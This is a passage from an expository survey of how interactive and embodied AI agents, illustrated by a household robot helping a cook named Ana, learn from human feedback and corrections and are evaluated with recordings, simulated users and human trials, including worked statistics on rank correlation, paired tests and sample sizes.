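| Movements the leader approved | 44.9% | 60.3% |
| Movements the leader disapproved | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| Instructions the leader cut short | 15.2% | 8.7% |

Some of this improvement came from people adapting. To measure how much, Suhr and Artzi ran the first agent again at the end alongside the last one, without telling leaders which they had. The first agent carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly, up from 66.7%, and the last one 83.6%, so people's adaptation explains roughly a fifth of the gain. Leaders had also begun to give fewer instructions involving several cards, which are more likely to go wrong. Ana might similarly stop asking her robot to lay the table and ask only for one plate at a time, which would raise its success rate even if it had learned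 nothing.

In a second experiment, an agent that learned from button presses did about as well as one trained on extra games between pairs of people, so feedback can replace much of the recording. Negative presses also helped. An agent trained without them reached 76.8% in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for one trained with both kinds. An agent that started with only a quarter of the usual demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but in the first round people rated only 2% of their games with it positively. Those people were paid to keep playing, whereas buyers would probably return a robot that performed so badly. Learning from users therefore depends on one of the other routes to make the robot tolerable first.

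An agent can also learn without buttons. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), the system wrote the instructions and people followed them. If they did something other than what the system had planned, the wording had probably been unclear. The system also asked them a few yes-or-no questions. Ana's robot could learn the same way by telling her where the flour is and watching which cupboard she opens.

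### Corrections and lessons in words

A robot corrected by a button press learns that it made a mistake, but not what the mistake was. *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025) studies what a robot can learn from a spoken correction when it doesn't know a word in the instruction. In one example, a teacher asks a robot to put "the two granny smiths" in a basket, but the robot doesn't know what a granny smith is. It picks up an apple, and the teacher says, "No. This is a golden delicious."

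From the teacher's correction, the robot learns a new name and a picture to go with it, and also that this apple is not a granny smith. The phrase "the two granny smiths" in the original request implies that there are exactly two on the table, so once the teacher has pointed them out, the robot knows that none of the other apples is a granny smith. In Rubavičius's experiments, learners that worked out these consequences did better than those that did not.

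The learner also weighs the teacher's effort in answering a question against the harm a mistake would do, much like the rule for when to ask about the mug. That rule used a fixed list of candidates, but here the list of things the robot might need to know about grows whenever the teacher uses a new word. The method relies on a teacher who knows the subject. If Ana calls a bramley a granny smith, the robot will learn her mistake and whatever follows from it.

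People can also teach whole tasks this way. Chai, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Language to Action*, give the example of a person teaching a robot to make a smoothie. The teacher tells the robot to cut a few strawberries, and it asks how. The teacher explains that they go on the cutting board, and the robot answers that it can't see one, so the teacher holds the board up. When told to put the strawberries in the blender, the robot asks whether to open the blender first. By the end, it has stored the recipe as a set of steps, each with the objects involved and the expected result, such as strawberries in pieces.

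People leave much of what the robot needs to know unsaid. Chai and colleagues found that, for a set of common verbs, people almost never name the tool, so the robot has to work out from what it sees that "slice" involves a knife. To check its own work, it also needs to know what slicing does to a strawberry. They sorted such effects into 18 kinds of change, including size, shape, colour and temperature, and had online workers describe the effects of common kitchen actions to give the robot a starting set.

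The lesson only arranges actions the robot can already do. Some industrial arms come with just three: opening the gripper, closing it and moving to a position. If Ana's robot can't cut, it can't carry out the recipe she explains until it learns cutting from recordings or practice.

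## Testing agents with recorded interactions and simulated people

An engineer who has retrained Ana's robot needs to know whether the new version is better before it goes back into her kitchen. The simplest test would be a list of recorded requests, each with the right response, like the question sets researchers use to compare chatbots. This can check the robot's first move but becomes unreliable after that, because what Ana does next depends on what the robot has just done.

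Suppose a recording shows Ana saying "pass me the other one", a human helper handing her the blue mug, and Ana replying "thanks, now the ladle". Given the same request, the robot under test asks, "The one by the kettle?" Ana might have nodded, pointed or fetched the mug herself, but the recording contains only her reply to the helper. A program that compares the robot with the helper would mark the question as an error. The recording also can't be used to test how the robot responds to "no, not that one", because the helper didn't hand Ana the wrong object.

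Another way to test an agent is to have people work with it and judge it. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team did this in the Playhouse, a simulated home where a setter gives tasks to a solver. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), each agent played about 2,200 five-minute episodes, which took more than 180 hours of people's time. The scores were also hard to compare, because people gave slightly easier instructions to weaker agents. The team therefore looked for tests that would take less of people's time and rank agents in the same order as live play.

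To compare two orderings, the team used Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between an agent's places in the two orderings and *n* is the number of agents, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

ρ is 1 when the orderings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If a cheap test swaps the top two of four agents, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

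| Measure | What it takes | Rank correlation with live play |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | A computer and some recordings | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | Researchers write each task and a program to score it | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | People watch videos of the agent and mark success or failure | 0.81 |

These figures come from variants of one agent in one simulated home. The reported significance levels imply only about 19 variants, so chance could have shifted the figures considerably. A rough 95% range is 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks.

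### Why the cheapest measures mislead

Log probability is the negative of the behavioural cloning loss, averaged over every moment in recordings kept out of training. It can be computed during training with no extra work, but it counts every moment equally, and nothing important happens in most of them.

In an invented recording of 100 moments, the person grasps a mug once and otherwise walks or stands still. Agent A gives the person's action a probability of 0.99 in the 99 routine moments and 0.1 at the grasp. Agent B gives 0.96 and 0.9. A's average log probability is −0.033 and B's is −0.041, so A scores better, although B is nine times as likely to pick up the mug at that moment. The DeepMind team also found that its good agents clustered near the best achievable score, which makes average log probability more useful for spotting bad agents than for choosing between good ones.

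Scripted tasks test whole actions. A researcher writes an instruction such as "lift the mug" and a program that checks whether the agent has done it. The researcher must define how high counts as lifted, and whether that height differs for a mug and a chair. Questions with open answers, such as "what are you looking at right now", are even harder to score. An agent can also do well on a narrow set of tasks while lacking an ability that people need. For example, an agent built only to move objects could score highly without being able to speak.

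### The Standardised Test Suite

The team's own method keeps human judgement but removes the live partner. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose scenarios from recordings of two people playing together. They took ten in each of 16 categories, 160 in all, from a month of play that they had not used for training, and they mixed easy and hard ones.
2. For each scenario, the simulator replays the start of the recording. The agent sees what the human solver saw, but its body repeats the solver's recorded actions.
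3. At a set takeover point, often just after an instruction, the agent starts to act for itself for a fixed time.
4. The simulator does this ten times per scenario, which gives 1,600 continuations for each agent.
5. People watch the videos, skipping through them if they like, and mark the first moment of success or failure. The agent's score is the share of continuations in which it succeeded.

In one scenario, the setter asked the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion with it, so it had recognized some of the words but not how they fit together.

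The method took less than a sixth of the human hours that live play needed, and raters correctly judged about 90% of the episodes with known answers. It also showed where agents were weak. An agent without vision answered questions reasonably well, probably because many had only a few likely answers, but it failed almost completely at following instructions.

People playing the same scenarios succeeded only about 73% of the time, though experts came close to 100%. Of the 100 failures the team reviewed, 25 were cases in which the player hadn't tried, and 41 came from mistaken or overly strict ratings or from ambiguous answers. Some agents had reached 73%, but a household robot should do better than a group that includes people who don't try.

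The suite's main limit is that the setter does nothing after the takeover point. The team could have kept replaying the setter's recorded actions, but these were unlikely to make sense as responses to the agent's actions. Because nobody answers the agent's questions, an agent that asks sensible ones could score lower than one that guesses. The team suggested splitting a dialogue into separate one-turn scenarios, but admitted that this would test real conversation poorly, because each scenario would begin from what a person had said and done. An agent tested this way would never have to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

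The simulator can also wait while an agent computes, so the team could rank its largest agent, which was too slow to play with people. That helps researchers who want to know what a bigger model could do, but it hides the delay, which Ana would notice immediately. In the PARTNR trials, people finished sooner with a smaller and faster model.

The method also needs a world that a program can restore exactly, which rules out a real kitchen.

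### Putting a model in the person's place

Testing what happens after the robot speaks requires someone to respond, and *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. The AI it tests is an assistant in smart glasses that sees what the wearer sees and can only talk, while a simulated person does the physical work. The assistant is more like a robot that talks Ana through a recipe than one that fetches mugs for her.

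In each round, the assistant receives the latest pictures and anything the person has said, and chooses to speak, stay silent or declare the task finished. The person, played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, turns the assistant's words into a command such as "grab the cup", which the simulator carries out. When the assistant declares the task finished, or the rounds run out, a program checks where the objects have ended up. The simulator doesn't stop when the goal is met, so an assistant can't pass by trying things until one happens to work.

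The benchmark, InteractiveBench, has 120 tasks in six categories. The table shows how many of the 20 tasks in each category the two best of 12 models succeeded at.

| Category | Example | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Help a new lab worker clear up by following the safety rules | 4 | 3 |
| Planning | Cook for guests with different allergies in 30 minutes with one oven | 5 | 5 |
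| Accessibility | Talk a blind person through cleaning a kitchen with broken glass in it | 6 | 5 |
| Decision | Work out which of two quotes is cheaper for 40 filters | 17 | 14 |
| Prevention | Remind someone who is leaving home that the fridge is open | 10 | 6 |
| Finding | Remember which cabinet holds the box with the missing tools | 8 | 7 |
| All tasks | | 50 of 120 (41.7%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |

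In 70% to 86% of failures, depending on the model, the assistant's first error was misreading the scene or losing track of what had happened.

Wang and colleagues ran two controls with the same simulated person. The person completed every task with a perfect assistant, so the tasks are possible and the person can follow good instructions. The person completed no tasks without an assistant, so every success depends on the assistant's help.

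The second result is partly due to the rules for the simulated person. In Decision tasks, the person is not allowed to read, count, calculate or choose. In Finding tasks, they are not allowed to work out where they left something. In Prevention tasks, they follow a private plan that leads to the mistake unless the assistant steps in. These rules keep a clever simulated person from raising a poor assistant's score. But the real Ana can read a label and often remembers which cupboard she used, so the scores measure help given to someone who contributes almost no thinking.

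### The same tasks as fixed questions

Wang and colleagues also turned the 120 tasks into fixed questions and gave them to eight of the models, which directly tests what a fixed prompt misses. They stopped each recorded episode just before the assistant had to respond, showed the model the pictures up to that point and asked one question. Another model compared the answer with a reference answer.

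All eight models scored higher on the fixed questions, by between 11 and 31 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 62% instead of 42%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 52% instead of 21%. The models' ranking changed less, with a rank correlation of about 0.78, but Claude Opus 5 fell from second place to fifth.

Task length explains part of the gap. A fixed Guidance question requires only the next instruction, while the interactive task requires every instruction to work. An assistant that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a seven-step task less than half the time, even if the interaction itself adds no difficulty.

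Length matters less in Prevention, where the gap was largest for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the fixed questions right but stepped in successfully in only 15% of the interactive tasks. Being asked whether the person should be stopped was a hint that something might be wrong, which the model had to notice for itself in the interactive version. Similarly, the planners in NormAct followed social norms more often when a prompt mentioned them.

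Interaction can also help. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on the fixed Decision questions and 85% on the interactive tasks, where an assistant can ask the person to turn a package over or walk around the room for a better view.

### Is the leading model really ahead?

Claude Fable 5.1 passed ten more tasks than Claude Opus 5. To see how easily luck could produce that lead, first treat the two results as independent samples of 120 tasks. With pass rates *p*₁ = 50/120 and *p*₂ = 40/120, the standard error of the difference is

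√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/120 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/120) ≈ 0.062.

The difference is 0.083, or about 1.34 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as more than chance, so this calculation doesn't establish that Fable is ahead.

But both models attempted the same tasks, so the samples are not independent. Tasks that both pass or both fail tell us nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the models differ. If *b* is the number that only Fable passed and *c* the number that only Opus passed, the difference in standard errors is approximately

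(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

Here *b* − *c* must be 10, but the overall pass rates don't reveal *b* + *c*. The table gives three possibilities.

| Passed by both | Only by Fable (*b*) | Only by Opus (*c*) | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 1.4 |

Fable's lead is convincing if it passed every task that Opus passed and ten more. If the two often succeeded on different tasks, the lead is about as weak as the first calculation suggests. The benchmark's per-task records would show which is true.

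A paired test would still not account for chance variation between attempts at the same task, because InteractiveBench scores one run per task, whereas the Standardised Test Suite used ten. A model that would pass a task half the time gets either full credit or none. Comparisons within a category also need caution, because each task is worth 5 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a written memory, its Finding score rose from 25% to 40% and its Accessibility score fell from 30% to 15%, a change of three tasks in each case.

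### Three people in the simulated person's role

To check the simulated person, Wang and colleagues asked three people to take its place in the simulator and work with each of four assistants on 36 of the tasks, six from each category. The table shows how many of the 36 tasks succeeded.

| Assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro as the person | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
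| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The assistants did about as well with people as with the model, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first with everyone. The order of Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol depended on who was acting. The check left out Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't help determine which assistant leads.

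Equal totals can come from successes on different tasks, so Wang and colleagues also compared results task by task with Fable as the assistant. On average, Gemini and a participant had the same result on 84% of tasks, compared with 85% for two participants. Given how often each succeeded, they would agree on about 52% by chance. On this measure, replacing a participant with Gemini changed the results about as much as replacing one participant with another.

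However, the check is small. If two people acting for the same assistant get different results on 6 of 36 tasks, the difference between their pass rates is uncertain by roughly 13 percentage points either way, so a moderate difference between the model and people could go unnoticed.

### Simulated customers are easier to serve

A much larger study found that simulated people made an agent look better than it was. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles typed requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same roles. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

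The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models built specifically to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models struggled to follow their instructions.

The conversations show why simulated customers were easier. One person who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for identification with only "Daiki Johnson 80273", forgot which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, supplied each detail in full sentences and finished in three turns. The table compares human and simulated customers across all the tasks.

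| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues scored each such measure by doubling the smaller of the two figures and dividing by their sum. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48 out of 100, and for short messages it gets about 7. They then combined the scores for four kinds of behaviour with scores for task outcomes and ratings. On this combined score, one group of people compared with another got 92.7, and the best simulator got 76.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulated person in InteractiveWorld, was one of the 31 simulators. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

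Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter in rating whether the task had succeeded.

Automatic scoring also had problems. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches the expected one, much as InteractiveBench checks where objects end up. People judged that 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were failures or only partly successful. Some of τ-bench's tasks and checks have known faults, which probably explain part of the disagreement.

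The participants were U.S. adults paid to pretend they had a problem with an order. Someone who could lose their own flight might be more impatient, which would widen the gap.

### How both results can be right

The two studies gave people very different roles. A τ-bench customer has a goal and private information, and decides when to share that information and whether to put up with a mistake. Models and people differ in these choices. The person in InteractiveWorld is supposed to follow instructions and leave the thinking to the assistant. An overly cooperative model fits that role well, and the three participants had taken on the same role. The check therefore shows that Gemini follows instructions about as successfully as people who have agreed to follow them, but not how Ana would behave while cooking her own dinner.

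The studies also compared different things. InteractiveWorld's check compared the final positions of objects, so two people could phrase their questions quite differently and still match if both put the pizza in the oven. Zhou and colleagues also measured the wording, and they collected ratings, which Wang and colleagues did not. Ratings can show that a simulated person is too easily pleased only if that person has wishes of their own.

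The simulated person in InteractiveWorld may be too patient on the Accessibility tasks. On those that Claude Fable 5.1 passed, the person performed on average 6.75 times as many actions as the shortest correct solution. The simulated person will follow instructions for as long as the rules allow, but a real blind cook might well give up, ask a neighbour or stop listening. Wang and colleagues plan to add simulated people with different personalities and skills.

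### What to check before trusting a simulated Ana

A check on simulated people is useful only if it covers the behaviour that the test depends on. *PACT*, for example, uses simulated people to test when a household robot should ask a question. Earlier work compared these simulated people's daily intentions with real ones collected over several days, and found that participants could match the simulated people's behaviour to descriptions of their personalities more often than chance. That is reasonable evidence about their routines, but the test depends on whether they answer correctly, how soon questions annoy them, and what they do once annoyed, and a realistic daily schedule is little evidence about any of these.

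For Ana's kitchen, an engineer would want to compare the simulated Ana with real people on at least these points:

- how much she says without being asked
- what she fails to see or hear while she is busy
- what she does after a mistake
- when she stops cooperating

The simulated person in the test by Kolb and colleagues noticed everything in view, so it would fail the second point.

Another approach is to test whether simulated people reproduce the results of experiments on real people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 published studies and ran them on ten language models. The Lego experiment would be a good test for an embodied partner, because real pairs worked much more slowly when a barrier hid the builder's blocks. If hiding the blocks does not slow a simulated pair, the models are probably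 not using what they see their partner do.

Simulated people should also differ from one another and make some poor choices. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, gave language models a hunting game in which two players can catch a stag together for five points each or settle for a hare worth one. The models' choices agreed with those of expert judges far better than 30 ordinary participants' choices did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.60 and the participants 0.07. This consistency is a weakness for testing robots, though Justus and Baber count it in the models' favour, because a robot that has met only sensible partners may fail with someone who changes her mind partway through a task. Telling a model to be cautious or bold made its choices vary more.

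A realistic simulated person may still test very little. Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, therefore also measure how much of an agent's range the simulated user brings out. For an agent with *N* tools, where *q*ᵢ is the share of its actions that use tool *i*, one of their scores is

−Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ / log₂ *N*.

If a robot has four skills and the simulated Ana only ever asks it to fetch things, the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if her requests use two of the skills equally and 1 if they use all four equally. Lu and colleagues also count the different failures that each simulator exposes. To measure realism automatically, they have a language model judge whether the simulated user's words fit its assigned profile, which tests whether the simulator follows that profile. They also had people judge realism.

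*HODAgent* (2026) describes tests of a humanoid robot with a simulated user who can interrupt it. To pass, the robot must satisfy both a rule-based program that checks whether it completed the task and a separate judge that decides whether its service was appropriate and accurate. Keeping the two apart is sensible, since a robot can complete a task but be rude to the user. GPT-5.1 was a generous judge in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so an engineer who uses a model as the service judge should first compare its verdicts with those of people the robot has served.

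Simulated people can be especially misleading in tests of how much people should be involved. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies how much say the person has in tasks such as rebooking flights and writing code. With the person as an equal partner, agents completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone, but giving the person still more control sometimes made the results worse. The point at which more control stops helping depends on how well and how willingly people help, so tests with a simulated person who is always ready to help could misplace that point.

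Telling a model to be more difficult is also not enough to make it act like a person. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one simulator, GPT-5-mini, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but it showed less emotion than before and expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. On 50 tasks, its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

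They advise comparing agents widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks that covers every kind and includes both easy and hard ones. If the agents rank in the same order and the main conclusions hold, the engineer has some reason to rely on the rest of the simulated results. The conversations used to improve a simulator should be separate from those used to check it, because otherwise the simulator may resemble only the people it was adjusted to match.

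## Testing agents with real people

The real Ana may find the retrained robot a nuisance even if it passes every recorded scene and works well with a simulated Ana. To find out, the engineer has to ask people to cook with it, which means choosing what to compare the robot with, recruiting and training participants, randomising the task order, measuring what happens and analysing the results.

### Choosing the comparison

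Suppose people make the soup successfully in 80% of attempts with the robot's help. The engineer can't interpret that figure without knowing how often people succeed at the same task under other arrangements.

| Who does the task | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| One person alone | Whether the robot helps at all |
| Two people | How much a good partner could help with this task |
| A person with the previous robot | Whether the update improved anything |
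| The robot alone | How much of the success depends on the person |

PARTNR's trials included the first two comparisons, so they could show that people did better with a second person than with a robot. The last comparison, with the AI alone, is easy to forget. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly at making decisions. A study that compares the pair only with a person alone will miss this when the AI is better than the person.

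Participants may also behave differently because they know whether their partner is a robot or a person. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they thought their partner was a machine. So if pairs of people repair more misunderstandings than people paired with robots do, participants' beliefs may be part of the cause. The engineer could add a condition in which a hidden person operates the robot. Participants in both robot conditions would then have the same beliefs about their partner, and any difference between those conditions would come mostly from how well the partner understands them.

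### Recruiting, training and ordering

Participants should resemble the people who will use the robot. Online recruitment is quick, but the usual filters exclude some of those people. For their study of a puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues accepted only UK residents who were fluent in English and had no diagnosed language, visual or cognitive impairment. Those criteria are reasonable for an experiment about conversation, but people with poor sight may be among the first to want a kitchen robot.

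Training should teach participants the controls and the task, but not how to talk to this particular robot. If the engineer tells them that the robot understands "blue mug" better than "that one", the study no longer tests whether it can interpret "that one". A practice task excluded from the analysis is usually enough training.

The order of conditions matters because people improve with practice. If everyone cooks alone first and with the robot second, they already know where the pans are the second time, and their improvement is wrongly attributed to the robot. Half should start alone and half with the robot. Habits also carry over, so someone who has spent twenty minutes with a poor robot may go on giving short, slow commands to a good one. Randomising the order spreads that effect between the two robots without removing it. If the habits are strong, each person should work with only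 one robot, which takes more people.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Whether the soup and bread are on the table | Who fixed the mistakes, and how close the failures came |
| Time | How long dinner takes | Whether Ana was free to do something else meanwhile |
| Steps | How much work the pair did | Delays while the robot computes |
| Robot's share of the work | How much it took off Ana's hands | Whether it took the jobs she wanted to give away |
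| Repairs | How often somebody had to fix a misunderstanding | Mistakes that nobody noticed, or that Ana gave up correcting |
| Words per reference | Whether the pair settled on short names | Whether the short names still work |
| Fluency | How well the partners' actions mesh | Whether they are doing the right thing |
| Workload | How hard it felt | Effort people don't notice or don't mind |
| Liking | Whether people would want the robot again | Whether it did the job |

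In 2019, the roboticist Guy Hoffman set out measures of how fluently people and robots work together. Some record how long the person is idle, how long the robot is idle, how long both are active at once, and the gap between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next. If Ana and a robot cook for ten minutes, with Ana working for eight minutes, the robot for five, and both at once for four, then Ana is idle 20% of the time, the robot is idle 50%, and their work overlaps for 40%. Ana's idle time would also fall if she had to keep wiping up the robot's spills, so these measures need to be reported with a success rate. Hoffman's other measures are questionnaires that ask, for example, how far people agree that the team worked fluently together.

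Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. A robot that asks about every mug might save Ana steps but increase her frustration, and only the questionnaire would show that increase.

### How many people

Suppose the old robot succeeds with 60% of people and the new one with 75%. If each person tries one robot once, the number needed in each group is roughly

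*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 people per group and 300 in all. Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% would take almost 1,500 per group. Few robot studies are close to that size, so many can detect only large improvements.

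The obvious way to save people is to have each one try many times, but ten people trying 25 times each are not worth 250 people. If Ana is good at explaining things, all of her attempts go better. Let *m* be the number of attempts per person and ρ the correlation between two attempts by the same person, from 0 (no more alike than attempts by strangers) to 1 (always the same). The attempts are worth about

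(number of attempts) / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, which is an invented value, the 250 attempts are worth 43. However many times the ten people repeat the task, they can never be worth more than 10/0.2 = 50.

Repeated trials help when the same people use both robots, because a person's skill at explaining then raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. They also show whether a person and robot improve together with practice, which a single attempt can't. But they don't make a sample of ten people more representative of everyone else.

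### Ten people from one laboratory

*Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical human trial. In DialNav, a navigator moves through a photographic model of a real building, looking for a room it knows only from a hint such as "the target room has a plant". A remote guide has the map and knows the goal but can't see where the navigator is. The navigator describes its surroundings in text, and the guide works out the navigator's location and sends directions.

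Han and colleagues compared an earlier agent with one trained on 238,000 additional dialogues that software had generated from existing data. Ten members of their research group took part, and each did 20 to 30 episodes in random order. Sometimes the person navigated and the agent guided, and sometimes they swapped roles. Some buildings had appeared in the agent's training and others had not. After each episode, the person rated the agent's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

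| Agent's part | Success, earlier agent | Success, new agent | Helpfulness, earlier agent | Helpfulness, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide, familiar buildings | 47.8% | 73.1% | 3.18 | 3.75 |
| Guide, new buildings | 14.3% | 44.0% | 2.10 | 2.52 |
| Navigator, new buildings | 13.6% | 20.0% | 2.16 | 2.24 |

The trial covered two roles, two agents and two kinds of building, which leaves about 25 episodes for each of the eight combinations (44.0% is 11 successes in 25). The guide's measured gain in new buildings was 30 percentage points, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 54, even if the episodes were independent. Its true gain in familiar buildings could be slightly below zero, and the navigator's gain could easily be due to chance. The new agent is probably a better guide, since it also doubled the success rate when two agents played together, but the trial is too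 small to show by how much.

The ratings changed much less than the success rates. In new buildings, the guide's success rate tripled, but its helpfulness rating rose by 0.42 points and stayed below the middle of the scale, perhaps because people still failed more than half the time. It is harder to explain in this way why people rated the earlier guide in familiar buildings 3.18 and the new guide in new buildings 2.52, since the two succeeded about equally often, at 47.8% and 44.0%.

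Conversation length is one possible reason. When two agents played together, the new pair exchanged about 11 questions and answers per episode in unfamiliar buildings, while the earlier pair exchanged between three and four in familiar ones. Ana might also reach the right room but be annoyed that it took ten messages.

People can also have a better impression of a robot than its performance justifies, as they did with the robot that answered "Got it" in the study by Chai and colleagues. An engineer can make either kind of robot look good by reporting only people's impressions or only the robot's performance.

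Testing agents only with each other may overstate how well they work with people. In new buildings, the new navigator reached the goal in 29% of episodes when its own companion agent guided it, but in 20% when a person did. With about 25 episodes, the gap may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the two agents had learned to suit each other, as Overcooked agents did in self-play.

The navigator asks for help whenever its confidence in the next move falls below a threshold, which Han and colleagues set at 0.9. In tests between agents, raising the threshold above about 0.5 did not improve success in new buildings, but it kept increasing the number of questions. The extra questions don't burden an artificial guide, but a person has to work out where the navigator is each time. If the agent used the same threshold with people, the extra questions may help explain why they found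 it so unhelpful.

The participants were also colleagues of the people who built the agent. They may have known what the researchers hoped to find, or had more practice with this kind of dialogue than a stranger would, and repeating the task doesn't fix either problem. The trial had no human pairs for comparison, so it can't show how often a good human guide would have succeeded.

### Why scores drift

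DeepMind's live tests in the Playhouse had far more data. Each agent had about 2,200 episodes with an average of 3.5 instructions, or roughly 7,700 instructions in total. If the episodes were independent and the agent succeeded in 75% of them, the margin of error would be under two percentage points. But a large sample reduces only random error, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes several ways people's behaviour changed the scores.

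People gave easier instructions to weaker agents, which can hide differences in ability. In an invented example, a strong agent succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, and a weak agent at 80% and 30%. If the weak agent gets mostly easy requests and the strong agent mostly hard ones, the weak agent can have the higher overall success rate.

| | Share of requests that are hard | Overall success |
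|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 50% | 70% |
| Weak agent | 20% | 70% |
| Weak agent, given the strong agent's requests | 50% | 55% |

The weak agent is worse at every kind of request but gets the same overall score. Even if the engineer tested another thousand people, the scores would still be tied. If someone has labelled the requests by difficulty, the engineer can score each kind separately and then weight both agents' scores by the same mix of requests, as in the last row. The engineer can also give everyone the same list of requests, but then the study no longer shows what people would choose to ask. DeepMind's team also ran sessions in which it told people to set tasks they thought the agent would struggle with. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* drew its recorded test scenarios from those sessions.

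People also learn an agent's limits, so a robot that never changes will seem to improve over a month. Any study that lasts weeks should test the agent's first version again at the end, as Suhr and Artzi did in their card game.

Finally, scores varied from one person to another, and even between one person's sessions. Some people word requests more clearly than others, and some are more forgiving when a robot drops a cup. If different people test the old robot in March and the new one in June, a difference in scores could come from the people rather than the robots. The engineer should test both robots in the same weeks, preferably with the same participants, and account for differences between individuals in the analysis.

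### A puzzle for a person and GPT-4.1

The benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues measures how partners talk as well as whether they succeed. It adapts a puzzle that Gergle and colleagues used with pairs of people in 2013. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker has to pick those four from a set of 24, some of them very alike, and arrange them on a grid. The two communicate by text. After a practice puzzle, each pair solves four more using the same four pieces in different arrangements, so it helps to agree on names for the pieces.

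Forty people took part, each paired with GPT-4.1. Half were Helpers and half were Workers. Within each role, half the pairs had a shared view, in which the Helper received a snapshot of the Worker's grid whenever the Worker sent a message, and the other half communicated only in words. Each of the four groups had ten people, and nobody switched groups. Poelitz and colleagues counted words and turns instead of time, because the model's response time would have affected the timings. A pattern with one piece out of place counted as a failure.

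The researchers ran no pairs of people themselves and compared their results with published studies.

| | Pairs of people in earlier studies | People with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a shared view | Better performance | More puzzles exactly right |
| Without a shared view | More talk, more confirmations and questions | No more words, and fewer questions and repairs |
| Accuracy with practice | Expected to improve | No significant change |
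| Helper's words with practice | Fall | Fell for human Helpers with a shared view, but not without one |
| Names for pieces | Partners settle on short shared ones | The model kept long descriptions, and people took up its piece numbers |

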